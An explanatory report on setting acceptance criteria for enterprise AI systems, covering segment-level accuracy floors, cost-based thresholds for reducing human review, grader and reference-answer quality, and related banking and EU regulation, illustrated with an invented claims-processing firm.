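# Evaluation Results as Acceptance Criteria for Enterprise AI, and Segment-Level Accuracy as the Condition for Reducing Human Review

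## Acceptance criteria, segments and human review: the basic ideas

An acceptance test is how a buyer or user decides whether to start using a product. Engineers run such tests on machinery before delivery, and software teams run them before a release. Organisations now apply the idea to artificial intelligence (AI). An insurer that wants an AI system to read claim forms first tries it on forms whose contents are already known. It then compares the results with conditions it set beforehand to decide whether to use the system. Some months later, it usually has to decide whether its staff may stop checking some of the system's output.

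Each of those conditions is an *acceptance criterion*, a measurable requirement that the organisation sets before testing and that the system must meet before the organisation takes a stated decision. The decision needs to be stated because results that justify releasing a system may fall well short of what would justify leaving its work unchecked.

The practice has roots in several trades. Factories that buy parts in bulk inspect a random sample from each batch and accept or refuse the whole batch on the result. Software developers adopted the acceptance test from engineering. Banks have long had to validate the statistical models behind their lending. US regulators issued a bulletin on examining credit scoring models in 1997 and broader guidance on model risk in 2011, but withdrew both on April 17, 2026, according to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), by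 the law firm Orrick. Their replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, by the consultancy Patomak, points out that the new guidance excludes generative AI (systems that produce text or images) and agentic AI (systems that carry out multi-step tasks), though it covers other AI models. A bank that wants a language model to read its forms will therefore need another source of acceptance criteria.

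### From true-or-false tests to statistical ones

In ordinary software, an acceptance criterion is a statement that is either true or false. In the International Software Testing Qualifications Board's *Certified Tester Foundation Level Syllabus* (2019), business analysts and testers write these criteria together early in the project so that they agree on what "acceptable" means. Test cases commonly follow a "given, when, then" pattern. For example, given a claim form without a policy number, when a clerk submits it, then the program rejects the form and names the missing field. A tester submits such a form and checks whether this happens. Because the program follows fixed instructions, it will normally treat the same form the same way each time, so one passing test is enough until somebody changes the code.

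A system that learned its task from data offers no such assurance. It may read the same form differently on different runs, because many models pick their output partly at random. Even a system that never varies will misread some forms, and nobody can predict exactly which. ISTQB's *Certified Tester AI-Testing Syllabus* (2026) therefore treats a certain rate of error as normal and describes acceptance criteria for AI as often statistical or threshold-based. Its examples include 95% accuracy for an image recognition system and 90% recall for a system that predicts defects, where recall is the share of real defects that the system finds. A single test case proves very little, because a system that mistakes one cat for a dog may still identify the next ninety-nine animals correctly. Only a large sample of the work the system will actually do can show how often it is right.

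"Accuracy of 95%" is only part of a criterion, since it doesn't specify which images are tested, who judges the answers or how many cases the figure is based on. *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (Liang, 2026) covers most of these points. Liang, who works at the software company Oracle, writes that a test of a system built on a large language model often combines a dataset, a scoring guide, a grader, a safety policy, a tolerance threshold and a statistical decision rule. Liang proposes a protocol but reports no experiment, so it is still unclear whether teams that work this way release better systems. The list is nevertheless useful for checking whether a criterion is complete.

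The *reference answer* is the answer the grader treats as correct when scoring an output. For a claim form, it might be the policy number, date and amount that an experienced clerk read from the page. The *floor* is the lowest value of a measure at which the system still meets the acceptance criterion.

The decision rule has to allow for luck. Suppose a system reads 196 of 200 test forms correctly, a measured accuracy of 98%. A system with a true accuracy of only about 95.5% would do at least that well one time in twenty. The 95.5% figure is the *lower confidence bound*, the lowest true accuracy compatible with the test results at a stated confidence. The confidence here is 95% and one-sided, meaning that it guards only against overrating the system. A careful organisation compares this bound with the floor, so 196 correct forms would not be enough to pass a floor of 98%.

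A system can also pass by luck if a team keeps adjusting it until it passes. To prevent this, the team sets aside a *qualification set*, test cases that stay unseen until all settings are final and are used only once, for the pass or fail decision. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes this rule in READY, a procedure developed mainly at Scale AI for deciding whether an AI agent is fit for a particular job. If a system fails, the team may not retune it on the same cases. Any change made after the team sees the results requires a new set.

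### Segments and quality dimensions

A *segment* is a group of cases of the same kind, such as handwritten forms or letters from one type of customer. A *quality dimension* is an aspect that a grader scores in every output, such as correctness or use of evidence. In driving lessons, for example, night drives and motorway drives are segments, while steering and use of the mirrors are quality dimensions because the instructor marks them on every drive.

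The following example is invented, and its figures stay the same each time the report uses it. A firm uses an AI system to read 10,000 claim forms a month, and the forms fall into three segments.

| Segment | Share of volume | Forms a month | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 80% | 8,000 | 99.5% |
| Scanned | 15% | 1,500 | 97% |
| Handwritten | 5% | 500 | 80% |
| All forms | 100% | 10,000 | 98.15% |

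The accuracies are the true long-run ones, which in real life the firm could only estimate from tests. The bottom line shows the *overall accuracy*, the share of all outputs that are correct. It equals the average of the segment accuracies weighted by volume:

0.80 × 99.5% + 0.15 × 97% + 0.05 × 80% = 98.15%

Before testing anything, the firm decided that it would drop human review only where accuracy was at least 98%. Overall accuracy meets that threshold, as does accuracy on typed forms, but accuracy is 97% on scanned forms and 80% on handwritten ones. If the firm looked only at overall accuracy, it would drop review for all three types.

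Quality dimensions apply across the categories in this table. Liang groups them under six headings (functional utility, factual grounding, safety and security, robustness, operational quality and business value) and gives each its own typical condition for release. For example, the safety condition allows no critical failures in the release tests, while the operational condition requires cost and response time to stay within budget. Liang keeps the headings separate because a single score can hide a trade-off, as when a support assistant gives fuller answers but also leaks personal data.

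Eventually someone has to decide whether a given output was good enough. Chatrath and colleagues use a rule that combines the separate measurements into one yes or no. Their test case is the retrospective audit of patient records, in which an agent might have to determine whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The grader checks the verdict, the evidence behind it, how the agent applied the governing clinical standard, and the steps it took. One possible rule counts the audit as a success only if the verdict is right and the process has no disqualifying defect, so that an agent can't pass with a lucky guess.

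Reporting on many quality dimensions is different from reporting on many segments, though the two are easy to confuse. If the claims firm learned that its system scored 98% on correctness and 99% on pointing to the right line of the form, it would still not know how well the system performed on handwriting.

### Releasing a system and dropping review

The firm must first decide whether to release the system while clerks still check every form. To justify this, the system only has to be useful to the clerks. Even at 80% accuracy on handwriting, it may save them time if correcting one reading in five takes less work than typing all of them. The firm loses a minute or so on each error that a clerk catches.

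The later decision is whether some outputs may go out unchecked, and here an error goes straight into a payment or a refusal. Chatrath and colleagues give a formula that makes the difference plain:

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

R is the reliability of the whole arrangement, including the people, measured as the share of cases whose final result is correct. *Coverage*, c, is the share of outputs that the organisation accepts without human review. The accuracy of those accepted outputs is a, and h is the share of reviewed cases that are correct after review.

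The firm relies more on the test results as coverage, c, increases. At release, clerks review every form, so c is zero and the formula reduces to R = h. The AI system's accuracy then affects R only indirectly, if clerks overlook errors, because h depends on how many errors there are to overlook. If the firm stops checking typed forms, c rises to 0.8, and the firm relies solely on the system's 99.5% accuracy for four fifths of its work. If it checks no forms, c is 1 and R is the system's overall accuracy of 98.15%.

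Another reason to require stronger evidence before ending human review is that the system's errors are harder to detect afterwards. While clerks check every form, their corrections provide a new measure of its accuracy each month, so a misleading test result comes to light quickly. Once they stop, a wrong amount in the records looks like any other until a customer complains. A mistaken decision to end review can therefore go uncorrected for much longer than a mistaken decision to release the system.

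The evidence must also be about the kind of form that will go unchecked. An accuracy figure for all forms together may be enough for a release under full review, because a clerk checks every reading whatever its segment. It cannot support a decision to stop checking handwritten forms, because the system performs quite differently on them. A measured accuracy above the floor is also not enough, since under READY a system qualifies only if the lower confidence bound reaches the target.

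Organisations seldom have to choose between checking everything and checking nothing. The *review level* states how much of a segment people check, and it can take three values:

- People check every output, as a pharmacist checks each prescription that a trainee fills.
- People check only flagged outputs, as customs officers open the suitcases that a scanner marks as suspicious.
- People check a random sample, as ticket inspectors board a few trains a day.

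Flagging needs some signal of which outputs are doubtful. This is often a *confidence score*, a number meant to show how likely an output is to be correct. Outputs below a chosen score go to a person. Despite the similar name, the confidence score is largely unrelated to the lower confidence bound, which describes the accuracy of a whole group of outputs. After the organisation has reduced review, people still check a random sample of accepted outputs, called the *audit sample*, to replace some of the information that full checking used to supply.

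Because each segment has its own review level, the claims firm can keep checking every handwritten form while checking only a sample of the typed ones.

### Benchmark scores and acceptance criteria

Buyers of AI systems often start from a benchmark, a published set of tasks on which anyone can score a model. Benchmarks are used to compare models, and their standard datasets make the comparison consistent, according to ISTQB's AI syllabus. Even for this purpose, the methods are still new. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sought comments on draft guidance for benchmark testing until March 2026, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

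An acceptance criterion, by contrast, concerns how one system does one job. The system includes the model, its instructions, the software around it and the people who check its work. Chatrath and colleagues measured how much the two can differ. They ran 16 agent systems on 750 clinical-audit cases and asked how much human review each would need to reach 76% reliability. Each agent stated its confidence along with its verdict, and the procedure accepted verdicts above a confidence threshold and sent the rest to a clinician. They set the threshold using one part of the cases and made the pass or fail decision using another.

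Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To qualify at 76%, however, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, a difference of 960 reviews a month on 10,000 monthly cases. Under a rule of this kind, the review burden depends on how many answers are right and also on how well an agent's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, which an accuracy score does not measure.

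The result comes from one job and one simple rule for sending cases to people, and it depends on the evaluators' assumption about how often reviewers succeed. A target of 76% would also be far too low for most work that nobody checks. The percentages will not apply to claim forms, but two models with the same score can still need very different amounts of checking there, so an organisation has to measure the amount on its own work.

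In presenting TEVV-Athlon, a framework for assessing AI systems in use, NIST (2026) similarly says that evaluation requirements and methods vary so much between applications that many parts of an evaluation have to suit the particular case. For the claims firm, this includes suiting the evaluation to its mix of forms. A benchmark made up almost entirely of clean typed pages could give the firm's system a score near 99.5% without including any of the 500 handwritten forms that arrive each month.

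## Setting the thresholds before testing

The claims firm chose its 98% threshold before it tested anything. If it had waited for the results, a manager who knew that the system read 97% of scanned forms correctly could have argued that 97% was good enough. Under Liang's protocol, the team starts even earlier, writing its tests before it builds or changes the system. It then watches the current version fail the tests and works on the system until it passes. The tests come from what Liang calls an acceptance contract, which states what the system must do, what it must not do, how the team will measure both, and who is responsible for the remaining risk.

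### What counts as a correct output

A floor of 98% is meaningful only once the firm has decided what it is counting. Suppose each claim form yields a policy number, a date and an amount. The firm counts a form as correct only if all three match the reference answer, because one wrong digit in the amount can cause a wrong payment. If the system read each field correctly 99.3% of the time, and errors in different fields were independent, it would get all three right on only 97.9% of forms. It would then fail a 98% floor for forms even though it would pass the same floor for individual fields.

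Someone also has to decide how far a number can be from the expected answer and still pass. *Building Deployment Gates for LLMs and AI Agents in Financial Services* (De Jesus, 2026) describes automated tests that grew out of work with one of the world's five largest banks. De Jesus writes for Langfuse, a company whose software records and scores the output of language models. The tests use questions about company filings and accept any number within 5% of the expected answer. That tolerance may suit an analyst's rough ratio, but it would allow a £1,000 claim to be read as £1,050.

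The names of measures can also mislead. In these tests, "response completeness" scores the length and layout of an answer. De Jesus points out that it does not check whether the content answers the question. A manager who saw only the name on a report could easily assume that it does.

### Conditions that may never fail

A percentage floor allows some failures. That is reasonable for misread dates, but the firm would not want the system to copy one claimant's medical details into another claimant's file on even a small percentage of forms. The firm therefore separates conditions that may never fail in testing from measures on which it accepts some errors.

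De Jesus sets thresholds before testing an AI agent that drafts updates to investors. At least 80% of the agent's work must rest on the evidence supplied, and its completeness score must reach 70%, but a single prohibited phrase such as "guaranteed returns" fails the entire run. The test set contains ten briefs, seven of which are designed to elicit a prohibited statement.

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) sets its safety floor at 95%. Maiorano describes this as near-zero tolerance and explains the remaining 5% as room for borderline requests. But the same percentage also covers serious requests, so an assistant could reveal a password in one test out of fifty and still score 98%. It would be safer to grade the borderline requests and allow no failures on the serious ones, as Liang does with critical safety failures.

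Passing such a condition does not prove that the failure never happens. An agent that avoids the failure in seven briefs designed to provoke it may still fail on the eighth, and a later part of this report discusses how many test cases are needed to rule out a given failure rate. It is also practical to keep the list of absolute conditions short, because if it includes minor faults, one odd test case can block a release, and managers may get used to granting exceptions.

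### A floor derived from costs

For the graded measures, the firm needs a number. When the decision is whether to stop human review, the number can come from the cost of errors and the cost of checking. Reviewing an output pays when

error rate × share of errors caught × cost of an error > cost of review

The left-hand side is the average loss that a reviewer prevents by checking one output. In the invented firm, checking a form costs £0.80 of a clerk's time, clerks catch 80% of the errors they see, and an error that slips through costs £50 on average. The two sides are equal when the error rate is

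0.80 / (0.8 × 50) = 0.02, or 2%

Review saves more than it costs only when the system's error rate is above the break-even rate of 2%. The firm therefore sets its floor for ending review at 98% accuracy, and the lower confidence bound has to reach that figure.

| Segment | Error rate | Loss prevented per form | Cost of review per form | Net gain from review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 0.5% | £0.20 | £0.80 | −£0.60 |
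| Scanned | 3% | £1.20 | £0.80 | £0.40 |
| Handwritten | 20% | £8.00 | £0.80 | £7.20 |

If the firm made one calculation for all forms, the error rate would be 1.85% and review would prevent £0.74 of losses per form. Review would seem to cost slightly more than it saved, so the firm would stop checking handwritten forms, where review prevents losses of ten times its cost.

The result depends heavily on the cost of an error, which is usually the hardest of these figures to estimate. At £25 per error the floor falls to 96%, and scanned forms could go unchecked. At £100 it rises to 99%. The estimate should also include losses to people outside the firm. If the system reads £900 as £90 and the claimant never notices, the firm underpays the claim and its own accounts show a saving.

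The average cost per error can also be misleading. If most errors cost £10 and a few cost thousands, a floor based on the £50 average is too strict for most forms and far too lenient for those where errors are expensive. The firm could treat large claims as a separate segment. If errors there cost £500 on average, the break-even error rate would be 0.2% and the floor 99.8%.

If clerks caught only 40% of errors instead of 80%, the break-even error rate would double to 4% and the accuracy floor would drop to 96%, because checking that misses most errors is worth less. The errors would still do as much harm, so the firm would do better to improve the checking than to accept the lower floor. It also needs to measure the share of errors caught, because a guess of 80% could be well off.

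The formula uses a single review cost, but handwriting may take longer to check than typed text, in which case each segment needs its own. The formula also leaves out the value of the monthly accuracy figures that clerks' corrections provide, so a firm whose system is only just above the floor may have good reason to keep checking.

### Floors taken from elsewhere

A team that can't estimate what errors cost may set the floor at its staff's current accuracy, so that the system does no worse than the people who do the work now. This is easy to defend to customers and managers, but it can set the floor too low or too high. Suppose an office's typists get 96% of forms right and its break-even accuracy is 98%. A floor of 96% would allow review to end when the system's accuracy is between 96% and 98%, where review still saves more than it costs. If the typists got 99.5% of forms right, the floor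 would be too high, and the office could keep paying for checks that cost more than they save.

If a second clerk currently checks what the first one types, the system has to match their combined accuracy. Even at the same error rate, the system's errors may do most of their harm to one group of customers. Tired clerks make mistakes more or less at random, but a system that confuses 1 with 7 may do so on every form from the same scanner.

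Another option is to base the floor on the system's own past results. Maiorano did this for an assistant that answers questions about marketing data. In early trials it completed about 92–95% of its tasks, and Maiorano set the floor at 80% to leave room for harder tests. A floor set this way is useful for detecting that something has broken, but it can't show whether users would accept one failed task in five.

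The weakness is plainer when a new version only has to be no worse than the last one. *LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026) tested software that sends support tickets to the right department. It compared four deliberately damaged versions with the current one, and all four failed, as they should have. Yet the current version sent only 38% of IT tickets to the right department, in a sample of 60. A much simpler program based on word frequencies scored 88% on a separate sample of 200. A rule that only prohibits decline would let the 38% version stay in service.

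Thresholds from outside the organisation need similar care. The ISTQB syllabus gives 95% accuracy as an illustration, and De Jesus uses an 85% floor for questions about company filings without explaining how it was derived. A threshold in a law or contract is a binding minimum. If the firm's own cost calculation gives 98%, the firm should use 98% when the contract requires 97%, and 99% when the contract requires 99%.

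### What follows a pass, a narrow miss or a failure

An organisation also has to decide in advance what it will do with each possible result. Maiorano reports how one set of rules worked over four weeks and more than 20 internal releases of the marketing assistant. Whenever developers merged a change into the main version of the software, an automated test ran the assistant through a bank of questions and measured five things. The test ran 38 times.

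| Measure | Floor | Range over 38 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed successfully | 80% | 91.5–100% |
| Research conversations in which the assistant kept the context | 90% | 100% |
| Response time that 95% of answers stay within | under 15 seconds | 8.0–14.6 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | 95% | 96–100% |
| Answers citing evidence where the question requires it | 80% | 50–100% |

A version that met all five requirements went forward. If any measure fell below 70% of its floor, the team rejected the version. Any other version went to the engineers for a closer look. This put the rejection line at 56% for evidence and 66.5% for safety. A version that failed 33% of its safety tests would have gone to the engineers rather than being rejected, which is hard to reconcile with near-zero tolerance.

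Of the 38 runs, 36 passed and two were rejected. Both rejections came at the start, when only half of the answers that needed evidence cited any. In those two runs the assistant completed 100% of its tasks by the test's own measure, so both versions would have gone forward without a separate minimum for evidence. No run ended in a narrow miss, so the study did not test how well the middle category works.

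Maiorano also reports that no version that passed led to a rejection later. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both judgements came from the same test and the assistant did not yet have outside customers. In a separate check, two people judged 60 individual answers without seeing the automated verdicts, and agreed with them on 67% and 63% of the answers. A second AI model rejected nine of the 40 answers that had passed, for faults such as invented product features and text that broke off early. Some of the disagreement is harmless, since a reader can't tell from the text that an answer arrived too slowly. But a release test should catch invented features.

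The question bank grew from 59 to 133 questions during the study, and the share of completed tasks fell slightly. Maiorano attributes the fall to harder questions, though only repeated runs on a fixed set could confirm this. An 80% floor is easier to meet on an easy test set than on a hard one, so a criterion has to specify the version of the set. De Jesus compares results over time only between runs that used the same questions.

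A criterion must also state whether higher or lower values are better. In Maiorano's published outline of the program, a version fails if any measure is below its limit. A team that copied the outline unchanged would reject a version whose response time was below the limit, even though lower response times are better.

The tests De Jesus describes either pass or fail. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet scored 81.3% on 150 questions, below the floor of 85%, so the run failed. This was a narrow miss, since a model with a true accuracy of exactly 85% would score that low about one time in eight. It makes sense to treat the result as a failure when deciding on release, because release requires evidence that the model meets the floor. The team might still respond differently than it would to a score of 60%.

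The claims firm's clerks keep checking a segment whether it misses the threshold narrowly or by a lot. After a narrow miss on scanned forms, the team might improve the scanner settings and test again on new forms. After a result like 80% on handwriting, it would probably leave that segment to the clerks and spend its time elsewhere. The firm should write down both responses before testing, because otherwise somebody will suggest testing the same system again until it passes.

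Finally, someone has to sign off on the release. In Liang's protocol, each requirement has a named owner, and if the organisation releases a system despite a failed test, it records who approved the exception and what risk remains. Changing a threshold also requires a written reason, because lowering one can change what reaches customers as much as a new model can. De Jesus likewise leaves approval to people and gives them a single screen showing what passed, on which test set and when.

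The signature means more if it comes from someone who will have to deal with the errors. In the claims firm, that would be the head of claims, advised by someone outside the team that built the system. The Federal Reserve calls the adviser's role "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts independent of the developers and with enough standing to get changes made.

### A floor for every quality dimension

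The two rejected versions of the marketing assistant had perfect scores for completing tasks and poor scores for citing evidence. A release rule based on an average of the two could have let them through. Komarla and Szymanski (2026), in *MERCI Cards*, propose a rule that prevents this. Both an AI model and human experts score each output on several quality dimensions, from 0 to 1. The team may release the system only if

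- the average of the AI model's scores and the average of the experts' scores each reach an overall threshold, and
- on every single dimension, the AI model's score and the experts' score each reach the floor for that dimension.

Each dimension can have a different floor, and the team records a floor of zero for any dimension that doesn't need one. If every floor is 0.80, a system that meets them all averages at least 0.80, so the overall threshold only matters if the team sets it higher. The team writes its choices, the scores and the decision on a "MERCI card" and issues a new card for each round of testing, including rounds that end without a release.

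Komarla and Szymanski applied the framework to a tool for criminal defence lawyers. California's Racial Justice Act lets people challenge a conviction or sentence by showing racial disparity in how the state treated similar cases. The argument is statistical at an early stage, and public defenders rarely have statisticians on staff. The nonprofit Redo.io, which Komarla founded, calculates the disparities with ordinary software and uses a language model to explain the figures in a report. A lawyer reviews every report before filing it.

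The test covered 30 reports and nine dimensions, such as whether the report mentions the sample size and whether it states the limits of the data. The AI model scored each report 15 times, and three experts scored it once each. The averages were good, at 0.92 from the AI model and 0.88 from the experts. But the AI model gave much lower scores on two dimensions, with 0.74 for comparing the different statistical methods and 0.75 for stating the limits of the data. The team decided to improve the system and test again.

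It had not set any floors beforehand, which Komarla and Szymanski acknowledge as a shortcoming. They calculate that a floor of 0.80 on every dimension would have failed the system on the two weak ones, while a floor of 0.70 would have let it pass on all nine. Once the scores were known, a team under pressure could have defended either floor.

The choice of grader also affected whether a dimension met its floor. The experts gave the reports 0.96 for stating the limits of the data, which would have passed, while the AI model gave them 0.75. But the experts agreed with one another little more than chance would predict, so the team decided not to rely on their scores in that round. Graders need to agree on what they are measuring before their scores can be compared with a floor.

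The rule covers only quality dimensions. Komarla and Szymanski assume that the reports are similar enough to average across all of them. The claims firm cannot make that assumption about typed and handwritten forms, so it also needs a floor for each segment.

Some teams combine their measures into a single readiness score. In Maiorano's readiness study, the score is a weighted average of six measures: task success, policy compliance, faithfulness (how well the retrieved documents support the answers), success at finding the right documents, cost and speed. The weights depend on what the organisation cares about most. Under the weights that favour speed, response time makes up 30% of the score and faithfulness 15%.

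A fast system can therefore score well even when its answers are poorly supported. In one run on questions about scientific claims, GPT-4.1 mini had a readiness score of 0.801 but a faithfulness of only 0.445. Another run of the same model, under weights that favour low risk, had the same readiness score with a faithfulness of 0.700. Someone who saw only the readiness scores would miss this difference.

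Missing measures make the problem worse because the calculation leaves them out and increases the weights of the rest. The questions about scientific claims had no scores for task success or policy compliance, so the weight of response time rose from 30% to 46%. A team that failed to measure its system's weakest point could get a higher score. Maiorano's reports list the missing measures next to the score, which helps if the person who signs reads them.

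Maiorano's system does have one protection of the kind Komarla and Szymanski recommend. A version that breaches policy can't pass, whatever its overall score. A similar rule for faithfulness, with any reasonable minimum, would have stopped the run that scored 0.445.

Weighted scores are still useful for choosing between candidates. Komarla and Szymanski used one to pick a model from 11 configurations. They gave the comparison of statistical methods five times the weight of any other dimension because it had been the weakest in the previous round. They kept the separate floors for the release decision. In the AI model's scoring, the comparison of statistical methods improved only from 0.69 to 0.74, so the extra weight did not make up for the weakness.

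### What laws and supervisors require

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess a person's creditworthiness, to test them before they go on the market or into use. Under Article 9(8), the tests must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life. The instructions for use must state that accuracy and how the provider measured it.

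The Act doesn't specify an appropriate level, so a provider that set a floor of 90% and one that set 99% could both argue that they had complied. The figure in the instructions may also come from documents unlike the buyer's. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system will therefore still need to set its own floor and test the system on its own applicants.

These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit assessment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

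US bank supervisors have taken a looser approach. The Federal Reserve's guidance of April 2026, SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7 of 2011 and contains no accuracy figures. It refers to the bank's own "established performance thresholds" and suggests that a bank consider adjusting or rebuilding a model whose results fall outside them. Banks generally validate a model before using it, but if the need is urgent they may use it sooner, with limits on its use or closer monitoring. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they may act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

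The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, and the Federal Reserve leaves each bank to determine suitable controls for them through its own risk management. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that the old rules fitted language models badly but criticizes the agencies for removing them without a replacement. It predicts that examiners will keep asking questions anyway. It also notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that SR 11-7 was legally a rule, although the agencies had called it guidance.

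The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the April guidance jointly with the Federal Reserve. Its accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), announced a plan to ask for information on how banks use AI. A further OCC bulletin on November 4, *Super Intelligence* (2026), introduced a framework for examiners. The name is misleading because the OCC uses "super intelligence" for everything that US law previously called artificial intelligence. The framework mainly covers generative and agentic systems, which SR 26-2 leaves out.

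In this framework, the OCC suggests that controls depend on what happens if a system fails. A simple program that can start payments may need stricter controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in its summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), that banks may set their measures and thresholds according to the same considerations and may monitor rare but harmful events as well as average performance. The firm adds, however, that the framework creates no new requirements.

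State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella organisation has published its own material: questions that examiners may ask about AI, documents they may request and a set of risk tiers (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). A bank that wants a language model to read loan applications can therefore expect questions about it from federal or state examiners. The bank still has to choose the accuracy floor itself, and a calculation like the claims firm's would help it explain to an examiner how it chose the number.

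## Scoring outputs: reference answers, human graders and model graders

Once the claims firm has set its floor of 98%, it has to measure accuracy on each type of form. It needs test forms, a reference answer for each, and a way to compare the system's output with that answer. A mistake in any of these can move the result by a percentage point or more, enough to turn a fail into a pass.

### Drawing the test set

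The best source of test cases is the organisation's own recent work. The claims firm could take all the forms from the past three months, sort them into typed, scanned and handwritten, and draw a random sample from each segment. A single random sample of 1,000 forms would contain only about 50 handwritten ones. If the firm tests equal numbers from each segment, it has to weight the results by volume to get the overall accuracy of 98.15%. The unweighted average would be 92.2%.

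People who pick test cases by hand tend to pick easy ones. If staff chose 900 typed forms, 90 scanned and 10 handwritten, the system would score about 99.1%. Leaving out forms that nobody can read also raises the score, since the system probably misreads those too. FurtherAI's *Underwriting Summary Accuracy* (2026), a guide from a company that sells document software to insurers, warns that most vendors quote 95–99% accuracy, usually measured on a few dozen documents they chose themselves. It advises buyers to group test documents by how they arrived, such as PDF, scan, phone photograph or fax. Automatic image-quality scores are poor predictors of how well a system will read a page.

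*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* illustrates how much testing on clean pages can overstate a system's performance. The 2026 benchmark study used 1,475 pages, each in a clean version, a digitally degraded version and a real capture, either photographed or captured from a screen. The content was identical across versions, so any difference in score came from the image. Across 58 models, the average score out of 100 fell by 3.3 points on the degraded pages and 11.6 points on the real captures. The ranking also changed. TeleOCR came first on clean pages with 87.2 but scored 69.1 on real captures, where Gemini 3.6 Flash rose from sixth to first with 75.7.

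Computer-generated documents are a cheap alternative because their correct answers are known from the start, but they are less suitable for handwriting. *ExtractBench Pro* (2026) reports that its synthetic handwriting was easy to tell from real handwriting because it came from fonts.

### Fields and whole forms

Suppose a longer claim form has 20 fields and the system reads each one correctly 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the share of forms with no error at all is

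0.99²⁰ = 0.818, or about 82%

Errors are rarely independent, because a bad scan can spoil several fields at once. The same field accuracy could leave 99% of forms wholly correct if all the errors fell on the same forms, or 80% if no form had more than one error, so the firm has to count wholly correct forms directly. FurtherAI calculates that its own published accuracy of 97% over 32 fields would leave only 38% of summaries fully correct if errors were independent.

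The right unit to score depends on the consequences of an error. Scoring whole forms suits the claims firm, but a property schedule of 500 buildings will almost always contain an error somewhere, so counting correct buildings is more useful there.

Scoring also needs a rule for blank fields. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems on 370 business documents and gave credit for correctly leaving a field empty. This is reasonable, but a system can then score well on a form with many empty fields while returning very little, so the firm should count missed values and invented values separately. Low scores on long documents came mainly from records that systems left out. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, scored 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages and 27.9% on those over 50 pages. A score based only on the values returned would have hidden these omissions. The benchmark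 comes from the makers of LlamaExtract, which took first place, so its ranking deserves more caution than its scoring rules.

### Making the reference answers

In a careful procedure, two clerks first read each form without seeing the system's reading or each other's. If their readings differ, a senior clerk looks at the form and decides. Some work needs specialists, such as the experts who coded the US labour statistics bureau's test set, which a later section describes.

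The clerks should not see earlier answers because people tend to accept them. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), annotators who saw a model's suggestions chose labels closer to the model's. When the suggestions were already filled in, all five annotators were significantly more likely to agree with one another. An organisation could mistake this agreement for reliability. The annotators in *WhoSaidIt* (2026) made their own judgement first and then saw the model's, and an expert settled the differences. This kept the first judgement independent while still using the model to find examples people had overlooked.

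Some disagreements between graders have no right answer. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), seven students spent about two years checking all 400,000 documents in a benchmark for sorting documents by type. They distinguished wrong labels from documents that fitted several categories or none, and reported unresolved cases separately. A document that fits two categories is a sign that the categories are flawed, and adding a third grader won't fix that.

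When people type in values, the share of matching answers is an adequate measure of agreement. When they only mark outputs as right or wrong, they will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two clerks each reject the system's reading on 2% of forms and give the same verdict on 98% of forms. They would agree by chance on 0.98² + 0.02² = 96.08% of forms, so kappa is only 0.49. Both clerks rejected only a third of the forms that at least one of them rejected. *BaFCo* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.974 between trained annotators of Bangla forms and the experts who reviewed their labels. Reviewing somebody else's labels probably produces more agreement than labelling the forms independently.

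Two full readings of 1,000 forms would cost £1,600 before the senior clerk looked at any, even if each reading cost no more than the firm's £0.80 check. Zhang and colleagues saved labour on ordinary digital documents by running several extraction systems from different model families. They accepted values on which all the systems agreed and had a reviewer settle most of the rest. A mistake shared by all the systems could therefore be accepted as the correct answer. On scanned forms, they had a person check every field.

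### When the reference answer is wrong

Even careful reference answers contain errors. *From Recognition to Reasoning* (2026), a test set of receipts, rejected any batch in which the annotations for any one field were less than 97% accurate. The finished set was 98.7% accurate, and its 1.3% error rate is uncomfortably close to the 2% that a 98% accuracy floor allows the system being tested.

Suppose the firm tests 1,000 typed forms and the system reads 995 correctly, but 20 reference answers are wrong. If all 20 are for forms the system read correctly, the firm counts 25 errors instead of 5. The segment fails because its measured accuracy is 97.5%, although its true accuracy is 99.5%.

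Wrong reference answers can also make a system look more accurate than it is. The system makes 30 errors on 1,000 scanned forms, so its true accuracy is 97%. If clerks prepare the reference answers by correcting the system's own readings and catch 80% of its errors, the six they miss are counted as correct and measured accuracy is 97.6%. If they catch only 40%, measured accuracy is 98.8%, and scanned forms would wrongly appear to meet the floor.

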